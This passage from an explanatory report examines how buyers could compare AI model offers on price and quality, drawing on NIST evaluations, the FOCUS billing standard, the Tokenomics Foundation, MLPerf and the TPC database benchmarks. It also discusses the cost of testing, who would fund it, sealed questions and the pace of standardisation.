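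Another NIST programme, AI Technology Evaluation, started in July 2026 with sealed questions as its main feature. Developers can submit models for testing on data they have never seen, and experts can contribute datasets and receive a comparison of leading models on them. NIST announced three initial tasks, all in image analysis, so the results will not help a firm that reviews contracts. Language tests may follow, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warns that early results may not predict performance in other applications and that publishing them is not an endorsement.

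The most developed standard for bills is FOCUS, a common format supported by the FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing technology spending. The FOCUS steering committee ratified version 1.4 in June 2026. *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026) explains that this version helps customers match their usage records to invoices and compare long-term contracts. *What's coming in FOCUS 1.5, and what is not* (FOCUS Working Group) describes the next version, which the group scheduled for ratification on 3 December. Version 1.5 adds labels for the model's developer, family and version, and for whether tokens are input or output and whether they involve the cache. It can also record a provider's own billing credits alongside the cost in dollars.

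These labels would remove some of the confusion over usage records, but providers may leave them out and still comply. Reasoning tokens count as output, and the new token labels do not include the effort level. A customer could see that a model's bill had tripled because of extra output, but not whether someone had changed the effort level from "low" to "max". A separate price catalogue, still in final review when the group described the release, would let customers estimate the cost of a job before running it. FOCUS does not cover the quality of the answers.

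The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, launched the Tokenomics Foundation in August 2026 to develop wider standards for the cost and value of AI. The new foundation plans to define token types, model the full cost of AI and standardize how cost per call is calculated (Linux Foundation, 2026). Cost per call would improve on price per token, but it doesn't account for whether the call succeeded, so on the offer sheet C would look six times cheaper than A. The plans also include a measure of how much work AI completes without human involvement, which is closer to what a buyer needs if somebody checks the work.

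MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a set of speed tests called MLPerf Inference. In its main category, companies run the same model on their own hardware and must stay close to a reference level of accuracy. These rules are a good template for comparing how fast different hosts run the same open-weight model. The tests cannot be used to compare two different models, and the results do not include what a customer would pay.

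The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify companies under it, but a certificate does not give buyers a success rate or a price.

Artificial Analysis, a private company, meets more of the requirements than any of these bodies. It publishes its settings and the harness for its business-project test, keeps some questions private and reports costs. It retries a request up to 30 times when a service fails, so availability barely affects the scores, and it measures availability separately. But sellers don't have to keep the tested version on sale, and the company has no power to inspect their systems or fine them.

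### Who would pay for the tests

Independent testing has become expensive. In early 2025, Artificial Analysis spent $109 running seven benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 running them on o1, an early reasoning model, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. By June 2026, running the Artificial Analysis index cost $3,357 for GPT-5.5 and $4,685 for Claude Opus 4.8 (Tunguz, 2026). The agent tests by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, and an independent reproduction cost $46,000.

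For a basket like the firm's, paying people would cost far more than running the models. One run of all three offers on 400 contracts costs $156 at the charges on the sheet. If a lawyer paid $150 an hour needs two hours to prepare each contract and its answers, the first set costs $120,000 and each quarterly replacement of 100 contracts costs $30,000. Split across 30 offers, a replacement would cost $1,000 per offer each quarter, plus a share of grading and auditing. A large developer could easily afford that for many baskets, but a small host might not.

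Database sellers paid for their own TPC tests, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes millions. Sellers who pay will tend to enter only the tests they expect to do well in, and an auditor they choose has a reason to please them. A standards body could reduce both problems by charging every seller a flat fee and assigning the auditor itself. Buyers could pay instead, but each would prefer that others paid, because everyone can use the results once they are public. Governments could also pay, though they may favour their own country's developers.

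Large buyers can avoid the problem by running their own tests. CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation in procurement, according to NIST. But private tests do not help small buyers, and a hundred large companies may each pay to learn much the same thing. Large buyers also struggle with bills. Priceline has found discrepancies between the usage its vendors report and its own data, according to The Next Web. JPMorganChase could surely afford its own tests, yet it is a founding member of the Tokenomics Foundation.

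### Secrecy, gaming and the pace of change

When questions are sealed, outsiders can't see faults in them that could lose a seller customers. Once the tester publishes the retired questions, outsiders can check them and the tester can correct old scores. Until then, sellers could challenge a result before a panel allowed to see the questions. At the TPC, a technical board investigates challenges and then the TPC's members vote. Since those members include the seller's competitors, a body for AI models would do better to have buyers and independent experts on the panel.

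A standards body would also need rules on who may own or fund a tester. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, for example, discloses that Andrew Ng, whose company publishes it, has invested in the tester Artificial Analysis, though the investment is not evidence of bias.

Replacing questions does not prevent all gaming, because developers can still train models on the same kind of task. The highest score on the TPC's TPC-A benchmark rose from 33 to 3,692 transactions per second, and Shanley attributes part of the increase to sellers learning how to run the test. But sellers also found and fixed real faults in their products along the way. Training models on contract-review tasks for a basket would likewise benefit the firm if the basket resembled its work. Buyers whose work is only loosely related to a basket face a greater risk, since developers might neglect abilities that no basket covers.

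Standards also take a long time to write. The TPC published its first test 15 months after its founding, and the first result came eight months later. FOCUS 1.5 was scheduled to take 14 months from the first choice of features to ratification. Developers release new models much faster than that, so a standard that named particular models or pass marks would soon be out of date, as happened with the Standard Inference Token. A standard would last longer if it fixed only the procedure, such as how to write questions, count costs and calculate margins, and left the questions to the tester. The EU's rule for rescaling energy labels similarly sets out in advance when the grades must be reviewed.

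Speed remains a limitation. If testing and approval took six weeks, buyers would have no audited figures for a new model when they most wanted them. The tester could publish provisional results with wider margins of error, but sellers would probably advertise those results without saying they were provisional.

### Who gains from the lack of comparability

Nobody has shown that sellers keep their offers hard to compare on purpose. What follows is inference from their incentives.

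Well-known developers probably gain from the lack of a standard, because buyers who cannot measure quality may pay extra for a familiar seller. Xing reports large price gaps between similar tokens, which fits this explanation. Sellers of weak but cheap models gain when buyers look only at token prices, and dishonest resellers gain the most. Companies that sell comparisons, routing or cost management also have more customers while the market is confusing. Several of the Tokenomics Foundation's founders are in that business, so they benefit from a common billing format but might lose sales if offers became easy to compare.

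The Linux Foundation's list of founding members does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Constellation Research's *Linux Foundation launches effort to quantify AI returns* also notes the lack of support from leading developers. The three companies may be waiting to see whether the project matters, or may prefer to work on standards elsewhere, so their absence is weak evidence that they oppose comparison. But the foundation cannot make their billing records or model versions clearer without them.

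Sellers disclose more when it makes them look good. In June 2026 Microsoft added average token use to the description of a new coding model. Tunguz notes that the model used about a third as many tokens as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark. The lack of a standard can also hurt honest sellers. Database makers founded the TPC partly because their rivals' exaggerated claims had made customers doubt even accurate figures. A host that runs an open-weight model at full quality has the same problem today when a competitor sells a degraded copy for less under the same name.
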